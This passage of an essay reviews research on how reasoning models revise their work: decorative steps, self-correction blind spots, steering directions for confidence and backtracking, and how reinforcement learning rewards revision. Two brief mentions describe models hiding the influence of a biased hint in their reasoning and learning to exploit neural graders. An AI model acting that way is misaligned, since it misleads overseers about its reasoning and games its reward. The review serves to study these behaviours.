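Suppose a model has correctly subtracted 60 from 100 to get 40, and then checks this by counting last digits: 4 × 10 = 40. To score the check, we alter it to, say, 5 × 9 = 42. With the earlier steps intact, the model's confidence in 40 falls only from 0.98 to 0.94, because the subtraction still supports it. With the earlier numbers altered, confidence is 0.60 if the check is intact and 0.10 if it isn't. These invented figures give

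TTS = ½ × (0.04 + 0.50) = 0.27

so the check scores quite high, although the model hardly needed it.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. The 2026 revision of their paper adds results for several newer models on the MATH problems. Nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's traces were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super. Larger models tended to have a smaller share of decorative steps, but Kimi-K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, had a larger share than Nemotron3-Super, with 120 billion.

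Most of these steps were ordinary calculations, so the result isn't specifically about revision, but some were checks. In one, a model that had already calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches wrote "Wait", calculated the figure to more decimal places, and rounded it to 4.14 again. Every sentence of that check scored below 0.005.

The score does pick out something real. Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. They also trained a smaller model on traces pruned in this way. It kept its accuracy of 88% on MATH while its traces shrank from 732 to 488 tokens. (The paper describes this as a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third.)

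### Redundant steps and idle steps

*Thought Anchors* reports that backtracking has unusual influence, while *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* lists it among its examples of decorative steps. Both can be right if most steps matter little and a few matter a lot. TTS scores fit this pattern. When a 7-billion-parameter model worked on AIME problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

The methods also differ in that Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues make it answer immediately. A sentence that proposes converting a number to decimal doesn't contain an answer, so it can't help a model that has to answer at once. When Bogdan and colleagues also tried forcing an immediate answer, the decisive sentence 13 looked unimportant. TTS will therefore tend to undervalue the sentence that begins a revision and credit the calculations that follow.

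Deleting a sentence creates another difficulty because the model may write it again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures this as resilience, the number of times a sentence's content must be removed before it stops reappearing. If a model rewrites a deleted check two lines later, the answer stays the same, so a test that deletes the check only once would make it look useless even if it is important.

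The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on who wrote it. In decision-making tasks, Macar and colleagues found that sentences they wrote had small and unstable effects compared with sentences the model had produced at that point in the trace. In mathematics, the researchers' sentences more often had an immediate effect. The model showed no reaction in the text just after the inserted sentence in 9% of cases when the researchers had written it, and in 32% when the model had. An experimenter's "Wait, is this right?" is therefore a poor guide to what a model's own "Wait" does, and whether it understates or overstates the effect depends on the task.

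A low score can also mean that a check worked as it should. In the invented example, altering the last-digit count barely lowers the model's confidence because the subtraction has already given 40. The check is redundant here, but the model would rely on it if the subtraction went wrong. TTS includes the sufficiency comparison to distinguish such a check from a decorative step, which scores close to zero on both comparisons. The score still applies to only one sentence at a time. If a check runs over four sentences, altering everything before the fourth also corrupts the other three, so the check as a whole may affect the answer more than its sentences' scores suggest. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

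### A correct check that the model ignores

In one example, Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers early in a trace but left a later, correct check intact. The model's answer contradicted the check and was wrong. In a second example, the model followed the check and recovered. The first case is more worrying than a redundant step, because the trace contained both the error and the correct check, and the answer followed the error. In the running example, this would be like writing a correct last-digit count of 40 and then answering 30.

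The forced answer weakens this as evidence against rational unity, because a model that must answer immediately cannot write that two of its results disagree. If it had been allowed to continue, it might have noticed the conflict, as the model with the binary digits did.

The researchers then used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a network's internal activations while it runs, to try to make models use the checks they had ignored. They found the direction by subtracting the average activations of steps that scored zero from those of steps that scored at least 0.9. When they added it to the ignored checks, models recovered the right answer in at most about 51% of cases, and in those cases the model could evidently have used the check all along.

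But the same direction makes models follow mistakes. The researchers took cases in which a Qwen model had answered correctly despite a corrupted step, and added the direction to that step. On the AMC problems, 55% of its answers became wrong, compared with 4% when they added a random direction. The direction seems to control how much weight a step gets, whether or not the step is right. A thinker committed to consistency must also give weight to the steps that deserve it.

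### The same error in two places

The fifth test in the earlier list is whether a system treats its own claims differently from someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same wrong answer or faulty solution either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, as though the model had just written it, and let the model continue. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

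Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that hadn't been trained as reasoning models. He used trivial questions such as 1 + 1, school word problems with a planted error, and harder mathematics with real errors made by language models. The table shows how often, on average, the models reached the right answer.

| Type of problem | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own reply | Own reply followed by "Wait" |
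|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School word problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportion of this ability that a model loses when the error is its own. For the word problems, the averages in the table give 1 − 18/88, or about 80%. Across all the models and problem sets, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, while "But" and "However" helped somewhat less.

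This is much better evidence that "Wait" is useful than anything in the counts, but every case contains an error, so we can't tell how often the word would have led a model to abandon a right answer. The doubts that Kim and colleagues added to failed traces have the same limitation.

Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot on average. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces solved 92% of the word problems when the error was in its own reply and 89% when it was in the user's message. The 8-billion-parameter version still had a large gap on the trivial questions, solving 46% when the error was its own and 91% when it was the user's. Qwen3-14B allows a cleaner comparison because the same weights can run with or without a reasoning trace. Averaged over the three problem sets, it recovered from its own errors 12% of the time without a trace and 84% with one. When "Wait"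 was added instead of a trace, it recovered 87% of the time.

So the ability to correct the error was already there, and little was needed to bring it out. Training can do this too. After Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, nearly all about subjects other than mathematics, its blind spot shrank by about three quarters.

The gap is harder to interpret as evidence about ownership. The ordinary models clearly treated their own replies differently from a user's message, but they were less likely to correct a false claim because it appeared as theirs. Ownership should make correction more likely. Someone who stands behind a claim has more reason to withdraw it when it turns out to be false, since other things they have said may depend on it.

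There is also a simpler explanation, unrelated to ownership. When a user writes "1 + 1 is 3", the model has to say something, and commenting on the error is an obvious response. When the model's own reply already ends with "The answer is 3", the most likely continuation is to stop, as the model does in one of Tsui's examples. Adding "Wait" rules out stopping, because a reply can't sensibly end there. Who is speaking and where the error comes in the conversation change together in Tsui's experiment, so he claims only that the conversational role matters. He does not claim that models recognise their own authorship, and they had not written the planted errors.

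The models' activations support that cautious version. In one Llama and one Qwen model, Tsui calculated the average difference in activations between the two conditions at the last token of the error, then shifted the activations for a model's own error toward those for a user's error. On the word problems, this raised the Llama model's recovery rate from 2% to 26%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. With a stronger shift, the model sometimes started a new turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to someone else's message. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

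The small gap in reasoning models doesn't show ownership either. A good proofreader would correct errors equally well wherever they appeared, without regarding any of the text as their own. To pass the fifth test, a model would also have to revise any other conclusions that relied on the mistake, but Tsui scored only the final answer.

Planted errors may also make models look better at correcting themselves than they are. Tsui took mistakes that three ordinary models had made and failed to correct, and showed each one, in a user's message, to the model that had made it. The models corrected only about 4% to 11% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, in which case treating the claims as their own wouldn't have helped.

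### Recovering from planted reasoning

A single wrong line is fairly easy to isolate, but a model's real mistakes often run on for pages. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started traces with longer stretches of bad reasoning: empty rambling, reasoning about an entirely different problem, an answer to a slightly altered version of the question, or an incorrect attempt at the right question. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and had been trained on R1's traces. The questions covered mathematics, science and programming.

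When asked whether one of these thoughts addressed the question, most models easily recognised the irrelevant ones, and the larger models did so almost perfectly. But when a model's own trace began with the same thoughts, accuracy fell by up to 92%. A general instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" directly after the planted text helped most with wrong solutions and with complete solutions to an altered question, where it raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

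This looks much worse than the reasoning models' results in *Self-Correction Bench*, although both studies tested some of the same models. The difficulty of the material probably explains much of the difference. Tsui mostly planted short errors in problems that are easy for these models. Yang and colleagues planted long wrong solutions, and only for questions that a small model had got wrong at least once. They also found that the models were much worse at judging such a solution than at solving the question from scratch.

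Yang and colleagues then read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model in which the planted text was the opening tenth of an irrelevant thought. The model continued the irrelevant line of reasoning in 28 of them. In 29, it stopped at least once to re-evaluate steps within the reasoning it had been given, but it never identified that this reasoning was about a different question. In 16 of 30 successful cases, the model went back to the question and identified that it had been working on the wrong one.

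We would expect these failures from a local error detector. The model could tell that the thought was irrelevant, but it didn't use that ability when it reconsidered its steps. Larger models did no better, and with short irrelevant thoughts, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. An abrupt change of subject is odd to find in one's own reasoning, and a person who found notes in their own handwriting about another problem might also be confused, but they would probably reread the question.

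Macar and colleagues inserted text closer to what a model would write itself. They asked a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions and added a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. From 40 questions where the remark had some effect, they chose traces in which the model gave the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the remark from the question, gave the model the opening sentences of such a trace, and let it continue. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it ended up with the wrong answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait" was also 30% rarer when the remark was present. The model could have rejected the biased reasoning at any point, but each sentence favoured the wrong answer only slightly and contained little to object to.

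## What happens inside a model before it revises

Altering a trace shows how a revision affects the answer, but not what made the model revise. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the cause in its activations, the numbers the network computes at every layer for every token. They have found several signals that make a model more or less likely to go back over its work. Most of these seem to track how well the work is going. A committed thinker would also have to register when two of its claims conflict, and there is much less evidence that models do this.

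### Finding a direction and steering with it

Each layer of a network represents the current token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find a direction for confidence, they average the activations at tokens where the model is confident and subtract the average at tokens where it isn't.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, averaging (2, 5, 1) after confident answers and (2, 1, 3) after doubtful ones. The confidence direction would be the difference, (0, 4, −2). Steering by adding half of it changes activations of (1, 2, 2) to (1, 4, 1), and later layers compute the next token from the result. Subtracting the direction pushes the model toward doubt. Researchers can also measure how far the activations point along the direction without changing them.

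The subtraction picks up anything that differs between the two groups on average. If a model is usually more confident near the end of a trace, the direction might partly represent position in the trace, so researchers have to test it on examples unlike those it came from. Steering may also overstate a signal's ordinary effect, because amplifying the signal could cause revisions even if most revisions normally have other causes.

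### Confidence and rechecking

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied the moments when a model states an answer and then either stops or continues. The researchers, from the University of Maryland and Emory University, used three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3, Qwen 3, and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. Each model wrote over 3,000 traces on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

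Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models stated that answer about five to nine times on average. They stated an answer 11 to 17 times in traces with two distinct answers, and 17 to 27 times in those with three or more. The models may recheck more when they are having difficulty, or more rechecking may give them more chances to change their answer.

After each proposal, the researchers had the model complete a sentence rating its confidence in the answer from 0 to 9. These ratings only weakly predicted whether it would stop. The rank correlation was 0.15 over all proposals and 0.22 within a single trace, though even a perfect relation would have reached only about 0.6 because few proposals are final. Models sometimes stopped without being confident, saying that they had spent a long time on the problem and would go with the answer they had.

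Cheng and colleagues then calculated a confidence direction from 100 proposals with high ratings and 100 with low ones. Directions calculated from different sets of questions were very similar. Adding the direction raised the model's ratings, as expected, but it also changed what the model wrote after a proposal. Ordinarily, a word such as "Wait" or "But" follows at least half of the proposals in the middle of a trace and about 2% of the final ones. Adding the direction at the end of a proposal lowered the probability of such a word by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points.

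For comparison, the researchers calculated a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence direction did but had little effect on stated confidence. Ratings differed by only 0.6 to 1.2 points between steering one way and the other along the commitment direction, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction. The two directions are almost at right angles. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction favours words like "flawless", and its opposite favours words like "questionable". The commitment direction mostly affects words like "However" and the marker that ends the reasoning.

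This asymmetry makes sense if low confidence is one of the causes of backtracking. Changing a model's confidence should then change how often it backtracks, but pushing it directly toward the word "But" needn't make it less confident, just as a parent can make a child recheck a sum without making her doubt it. If "Wait" were only a verbal habit, we wouldn't expect a direction derived from confidence ratings to control it so well.

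The researchers also kept steering while the model continued from an answer in the middle of a trace. The table shows how many more or fewer answer proposals followed.

| Model | Traces with one distinct answer | Average proposals in those traces | Later proposals with confidence added | Later proposals with confidence subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 84.4% | 8.6 | −6.2 | +6.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.3% | 6.0 | −2.0 | +4.9 |
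| Qwen trained on R1's traces | 87.6% | 4.7 | −4.4 | +3.3 |

Adding confidence shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average, and subtracting it lengthened the rest by 2,511. Accuracy hardly changed, partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it steady. When they added a little confidence from the first token onward, traces became 8% to 20% shorter and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo 3 dropped from 80.8% to 75.8% on AIME 2026, although that figure is uncertain because the exam has only 30 problems. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering reduced the average loss in accuracy to at most 0.7 points, presumably because doubt is most useful while a model is still choosing an approach.

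In one AIME problem about sets of integers, Olmo 3 proposed the correct answer, 107, because it couldn't find anything better. It then wrote that the answer might be smaller, since this was an Olympiad problem, and kept reasoning. When steering added confidence, it proposed 107 and stopped. The doubt that steering removed came from the type of problem, and nothing in the model's reasoning contradicted 107.

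### Confidence in undisturbed traces

Steering may exaggerate a signal's ordinary role, so it helps to know whether models also revise more when they are less confident without steering. In Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, activations along the confidence direction predicted stopping (correlations of 0.49 and 0.64) better than the stated ratings did on the same answers (0.33 and 0.26). In the model trained on R1's traces, these activations didn't predict stopping, but in all three models they predicted the probability of a backtracking word.

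*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured uncertainty by how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. When an 8-billion-parameter model worked on school word problems, this spread averaged 0.73 in steps just before a reflection and 0.60 before other steps. The difference is clear over 50,000 pairs of steps, but the two groups overlap so much that the spread couldn't reliably predict individual reflections.

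They also found a direction for reflection and used it to suppress rechecking. A 14-billion-parameter model then generated 43% fewer tokens on the word problems and lost less than a tenth of a point in accuracy. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it generated 32% fewer tokens and lost 2.2 points, while the 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.8. So most rechecks were unnecessary on the easy problems, but some on the harder problems improved accuracy.

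In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on general knowledge questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. The abstract says that such steps occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but this difference doesn't support so strong a claim, because R1 still reconsidered about half as often when its answer was never in doubt.

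Revision is more common in traces where a model is unsure, but it doesn't reliably follow changes in the model's expected answer. On the general knowledge questions, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This pattern disappeared on harder science questions, and in gpt-oss the revisions tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially with the length of the window.

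### A signal from before the word "wait"

If a direction controls backtracking merely by making "Wait" more probable, that supports the deflationary reading. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. GPT-4o marked where the model backtracked in 300 traces. The researchers averaged the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the overall average activation.

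The researchers computed one direction from the reasoning model's activations and another from those of the base model, the ordinary Llama that DeepSeek had started from, as it read the same traces. The two directions were similar, and adding either one made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. Neither had this effect on the base model. The base model therefore already represents something that the reasoning model uses to start backtracking. The next section discusses how training establishes this use.

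Several things suggest that this direction does more than make the word "wait" more likely. It comes from text that precedes the word. When Ward and colleagues calculated which tokens the base model's direction favours, "wait" and "but" weren't among them. Directions from later layers did favour those words, but they were worse at causing backtracking. The direction also didn't work in the base model, as it should have if it only made "wait" more likely.

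Ward and colleagues conclude that the direction represents some more abstract concept, but they don't know which. It is present in much of a trace, sometimes without backtracking, and backtracking also occurs without it. They therefore suspect it is one of several triggers. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "Wait" more often, though less than adding the direction did. They measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so the experiment can't show whether the extra backtracking corrected anything.

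### Being on the right track

One candidate for the abstract concept is a running estimate of whether the current approach will succeed. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for such an estimate in Qwen3-8B using 300 artificial conversations. In each, an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies +1 or −1. Once the assistant has discovered the rule, its text should look more promising just after the dash than just before it. The researchers call the difference between Qwen's average activations at those two points the value axis.

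These conversations didn't involve mathematics, but the axis was also related to backtracking on AIME problems. Traces with backtracking phrases had lower readings along the axis, and the readings fell sharply just before the model backtracked. Steering toward high value made backtracking rarer and raised the model's stated confidence that it would answer correctly. Steering toward low value did the opposite. A verbal habit alone wouldn't explain why an axis derived from a guessing game about paragraphs has these effects on math problems.

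But the reading on the axis can change for reasons unrelated to whether the work is right. The researchers compared correct computer programs with damaged versions of them. The axis separated correct programs from damaged ones best when the researchers had shuffled the lines, and next best when they had replaced the variable names with single letters. It did worse with real bugs and syntax errors. Replacing the names makes a program harder to read without changing what it does, so the axis seems to respond partly to how the code looks.

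In another experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a short list. After training, that word had the highest reading among the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When the researchers told some of these models to use the preferred word in variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did when steered toward high value. Because a variable's name can raise this signal, the signal isn't a judgment about whether the steps fit together, even though it can influence how much a model checks its work.

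### Recovering from a push off topic

A model may also restart because its text has clearly gone off topic. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, produced such cases by steering models toward unrelated subjects while they answered "explain how" questions. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability, steering it toward body positions made it write about standing, sitting and lying down. Although the steering continued, the model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

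This model restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families improved in less than 1%. None of these is a reasoning model, and there were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering.

A control experiment showed that reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, which suggests that the recovery doesn't require an internal monitor that notices the interference. The researchers put the off-topic openings at the start of fresh answers and let the same model continue without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about half under steering, so steering hinders recovery.

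What happens after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers compared continuations under steering in three conditions. The average relevance score was 8.7 with no helpful text before the continuation, 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as the model's correction, and 54.5 after the correction itself. The correction may work better because it explicitly rejects the digression, or because self-correction engages other mechanisms in the network.

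McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 features of the activations that distinguish answers paired with their own questions from answers paired with the wrong ones. Switching these features off reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features with similar activity didn't reduce successful recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarting, though most restarts still happened without them. They are closer to a conflict detector than a general measure of confidence is, but the conflict is between the answer and the question, and an answer that stays on the subject can still contradict itself.

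### Backtracking without words

A purely verbal habit can't explain backtracking in a model that writes nothing while it reasons. Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind, passes its activations through the same few layers repeatedly before answering. Its training varied the number of passes, so researchers can stop it after any pass and see which answer it would have given.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, tracked which answer option led at each of 30 passes on 260 four-option questions. They counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three passes in a row and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. On a question about how starfish are classified, "fish" led at first and "echinoderm" later overtook it.

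Backtracking occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest. But in the written traces that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied, changes of strategy were associated with lower accuracy in mathematics. Neither comparison shows how backtracking affects accuracy.

In 72% of backtracks, the model gave up the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as "fish" is to "starfish". It gave up the second closest in 22% and the least close in 6%. Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance rate of 25%, but the three figures add up to 100%, so a third is the fairer comparison. The model changed to the correct answer in 52% of backtracks and to another wrong answer in the rest. Choosing at random among the three remaining options would have given the correct answer only a third of the time.

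The model also took more passes on harder questions. It took 54% more to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was correct, its probabilities stayed spread out to the end.

These results weaken the objection that self-correction is only a style of writing, because they show that a network can drop a leading answer for a better one with no phrase to imitate. They don't show that R1's "Wait" reflects a similar process, since Huginn is a small model with an unusual design. A change in the leading answer also doesn't mean that anything in the network found a mistake. In an election count, one candidate may lead until the results from the cities arrive, even though none of the earlier votes was wrong. Similarly, "echinoderm" might overtake "fish" because the information that favours it takes more passes to have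 an effect.

### Doubting an answer and detecting a conflict

A confidence signal that causes revision has a function, so a model that responds to it is doing more than repeating a phrase. But a model can have low confidence without having found a contradiction, just as a person can doubt a sum because she is tired or the problem is hard. In the running example, a model gets 30 by subtraction and 40 by counting last digits. Low confidence might lead it to write "Wait", but the same signal could appear halfway through a difficult integral with no conflicting results. To resolve the conflict between 30 and 40, the model has to represent that they can't both be right.

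Some signals may reflect only how difficult a problem is. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be wrong. Given one wrong trace and one right one, their best-studied probe identified the wrong one about 95% of the time. From the first step alone, the probe reached 79%, compared with 59% for a text-only classifier. When the researchers compared traces on the same problem, wrong ones still tended to get higher error scores in ordinary models. They found no such difference in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, so the probe may mostly have been detecting hard problems in that model, although only 14 problems allowed the comparison.

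Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to improve reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points, asking for a revision when the probe indicated an error didn't help, and replacing activations with those from correct traces often made performance worse. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Cheng and colleagues' steering results can still hold, because that study mainly measured rechecking rather than accuracy, and a signal can make a model recheck without helping it find the mistake.

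In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found a signal that can conflict with an answer the model has already given. They point out that a model can't detect errors from the probabilities it used to choose its answer, since the chosen answer always scores highest. It needs a second, partly independent evaluation. They had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions without any reasoning, judge whether its answer was correct, and then answer again.

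Gemma approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its activations at the line break just after the answer predicted which errors it would catch much better than its stated confidence did, even before the network had processed the request to check. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, the activations at the line break were enough to restore error detection. So the network can produce an answer and still evaluate it unfavorably. This evaluation measures how well the answer fits the question, given the information stored in the model. It doesn't compare the answer with the model's other claims, and these answers had no reasoning steps that could conflict.

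Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, did study such steps. They began traces with a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let the model continue. On school word problems, three models trained on R1's traces reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. In one, the reasoning ended with $20 and the final answer was $18. The models corrected the error openly in less than 6% of cases. (In their unaltered traces, a right answer after wrong reasoning was very rare, at under 2%.)

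The researchers took the activations in final answers that silently corrected an error in the reasoning, and subtracted the activations in final answers that followed clean reasoning. The resulting direction promotes "Wait" and "however", and it affects error correction. On the word problems with false sums, adding the direction raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The direction might represent a conflict between the reasoning and the answer. It might equally represent that something earlier looks wrong, because every corrected trace contained an error and no clean trace did. And a model that concludes $20 in its reasoning and then answers $18 without comment has got the answer right but left the contradiction in place.

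### Comparing two figures

The most direct evidence of a network comparing two claims comes from small, non-reasoning models. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four such models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, short word problems with worked solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. Some solutions contradicted themselves, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples."

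The researchers traced the verdict to a small part of the network that included what they call consistency heads. An attention head is a component that lets the processing of one token draw on earlier ones. Consistency heads register whether two stated figures agree, connecting the result of the sum with the final answer strongly when the digits match and weakly when they don't.

Consistency heads respond only to whether two figures agree. When a solution contained the same error twice, giving 16 as both the sum and the number of apples, the smallest general-purpose model classified only about 12% of the test pairs correctly. When the researchers replaced the activations of six consistency heads with activations from a prompt where the two figures differed, the model became much better at labelling the solution invalid. Replacing the activations of six other heads didn't have this effect.

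All four models could compute 5 + 8 correctly, but only in later layers, after the comparison had taken place. Feeding activations from a later layer back into an early one raised the smallest model's accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points. In List and Pettit's terms, the heads check whether a model's attitudes fit one another, but they do so before the knowledge needed to check those attitudes against the evidence is available.

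Matching digits is a real but very limited way to detect inconsistency, because most conflicts don't consist of two different numbers where there should be one. Suppose a model calculates that 70 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5, and that 40 are not. These counts conflict because they have to add up to 100, but matching digits won't reveal this.

### A test for conflict

An experiment could separate conflict from confidence by using every combination of the right and wrong figures in the running example.

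| | "40 are left over" | "30 are left over" |
|---|---|---|
| "60 are divisible by 2 or 5" | Consistent, both true | Conflict |
| "70 are divisible by 2 or 5" | Conflict | Consistent, both false |

Each figure appears once in a consistent pair and once in a conflicting one. If researchers subtract the average activations for the two consistent pairs from the average for the two conflicting pairs, anything that depends on one figure alone cancels out. The difference should depend on how the figures combine. General confidence would probably produce a different pattern, highest for 60 with 40 and lowest for 70 with 30, even though both pairs are consistent.

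The resulting direction would also have to work for other conflicts, such as those in a train timetable or a legal argument. Adding it should make the model return to the two conflicting claims rather than start a general recheck, and removing it should prevent revisions that follow a contradiction without affecting other rechecks. A stricter test would use sets like the hiring panel's four judgments, which conflict only when taken together.

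None of the studies above includes a test of this kind, but Kim and colleagues' work provides material for a first comparison. They sorted successful corrections by whether an explicit sign of error had appeared before the model reconsidered. If low confidence alone drives revision, activations just before the two kinds of correction should differ only in how low the confidence is. If models also represent conflicts, a further signal should appear before corrections that follow a contradiction but not before those that began with a suspicion.

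## How training produces revision

Training studies mostly support the claims that models take phrases such as "Wait" from human writing and that rewarding right answers makes those phrases more frequent. The deflationary reading often rests on these two claims and a third, that there is nothing more to explain. The studies don't establish the third claim, and some suggest that revision can keep working after the familiar phrases have gone.

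### From a reward for answers to more revision

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes 16 answers and a program scores them. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes every token in that answer more probable in future, and a negative one makes every token less probable.

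Suppose the model attempts the counting problem from the running example 16 times and gets it right in 4. Ignoring the reward for format, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose also that three of the right traces and three of the wrong ones contain a revision. The advantages of those six traces total about +3.5, and those of the other ten about −3.5, so the update favours revising. The total for the traces with revisions would have been zero if only one right trace and three wrong ones had contained one, and the update could not have reinforced revising if the model had never revised.

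The three successful revisions may have little in common. One trace finds the double counting and corrects both 70 and 30. Another switches to counting last digits and never withdraws the 70. The third has the right figures from the start and only rechecks them. Consistency affects the reward only when it affects the final answer, so all three get 1.73 on every token. A trace that corrects 70 to 60 but leaves 30 as its answer gets −0.58 on every token, including the tokens of the valid correction.

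According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek deliberately avoided using neural networks to grade the reasoning process because models learn to exploit such graders in large-scale training. The company also suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

Longer traces are weaker evidence of reflection than they look, because the training algorithm may lengthen them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the standard form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens therefore gets only a quarter of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 tokens gets. This pushes the model toward long wrong answers, which leave more room for words like "Wait". When they removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of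 R1-Zero's answers after 8,200 training steps, and both length and accuracy jumped then.

### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues also tested whether base models revise before any reinforcement learning, giving several of them 500 questions from the MATH set. One was DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Its answers already included "Aha" and "wait". In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it broke off with a stage direction that looks like something from an internet forum: "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

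Liu and colleagues counted self-reflection only where a list of phrases and GPT-4o-mini both detected it, because each method alone made mistakes. For example, one answer contained "check again" only as an instruction to try the next number. Llama models often wrote "think again", while Qwen models more often used phrases such as "double-check" and "re-examine". The researchers suspect that differences in the pretraining text explain this.

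Reinforcement learning therefore didn't introduce the phrases, though R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model. To test whether answers with reflection were more accurate, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of a set of questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. This comparison controls for differences between questions, but reflection may still occur mostly in attempts that are going badly.

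DeepSeek's later account is consistent with both sources. In the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that reflection "seemed to emerge organically" during training. They also conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which fits Ward and colleagues' finding of a backtracking direction in a base model that didn't itself backtrack.

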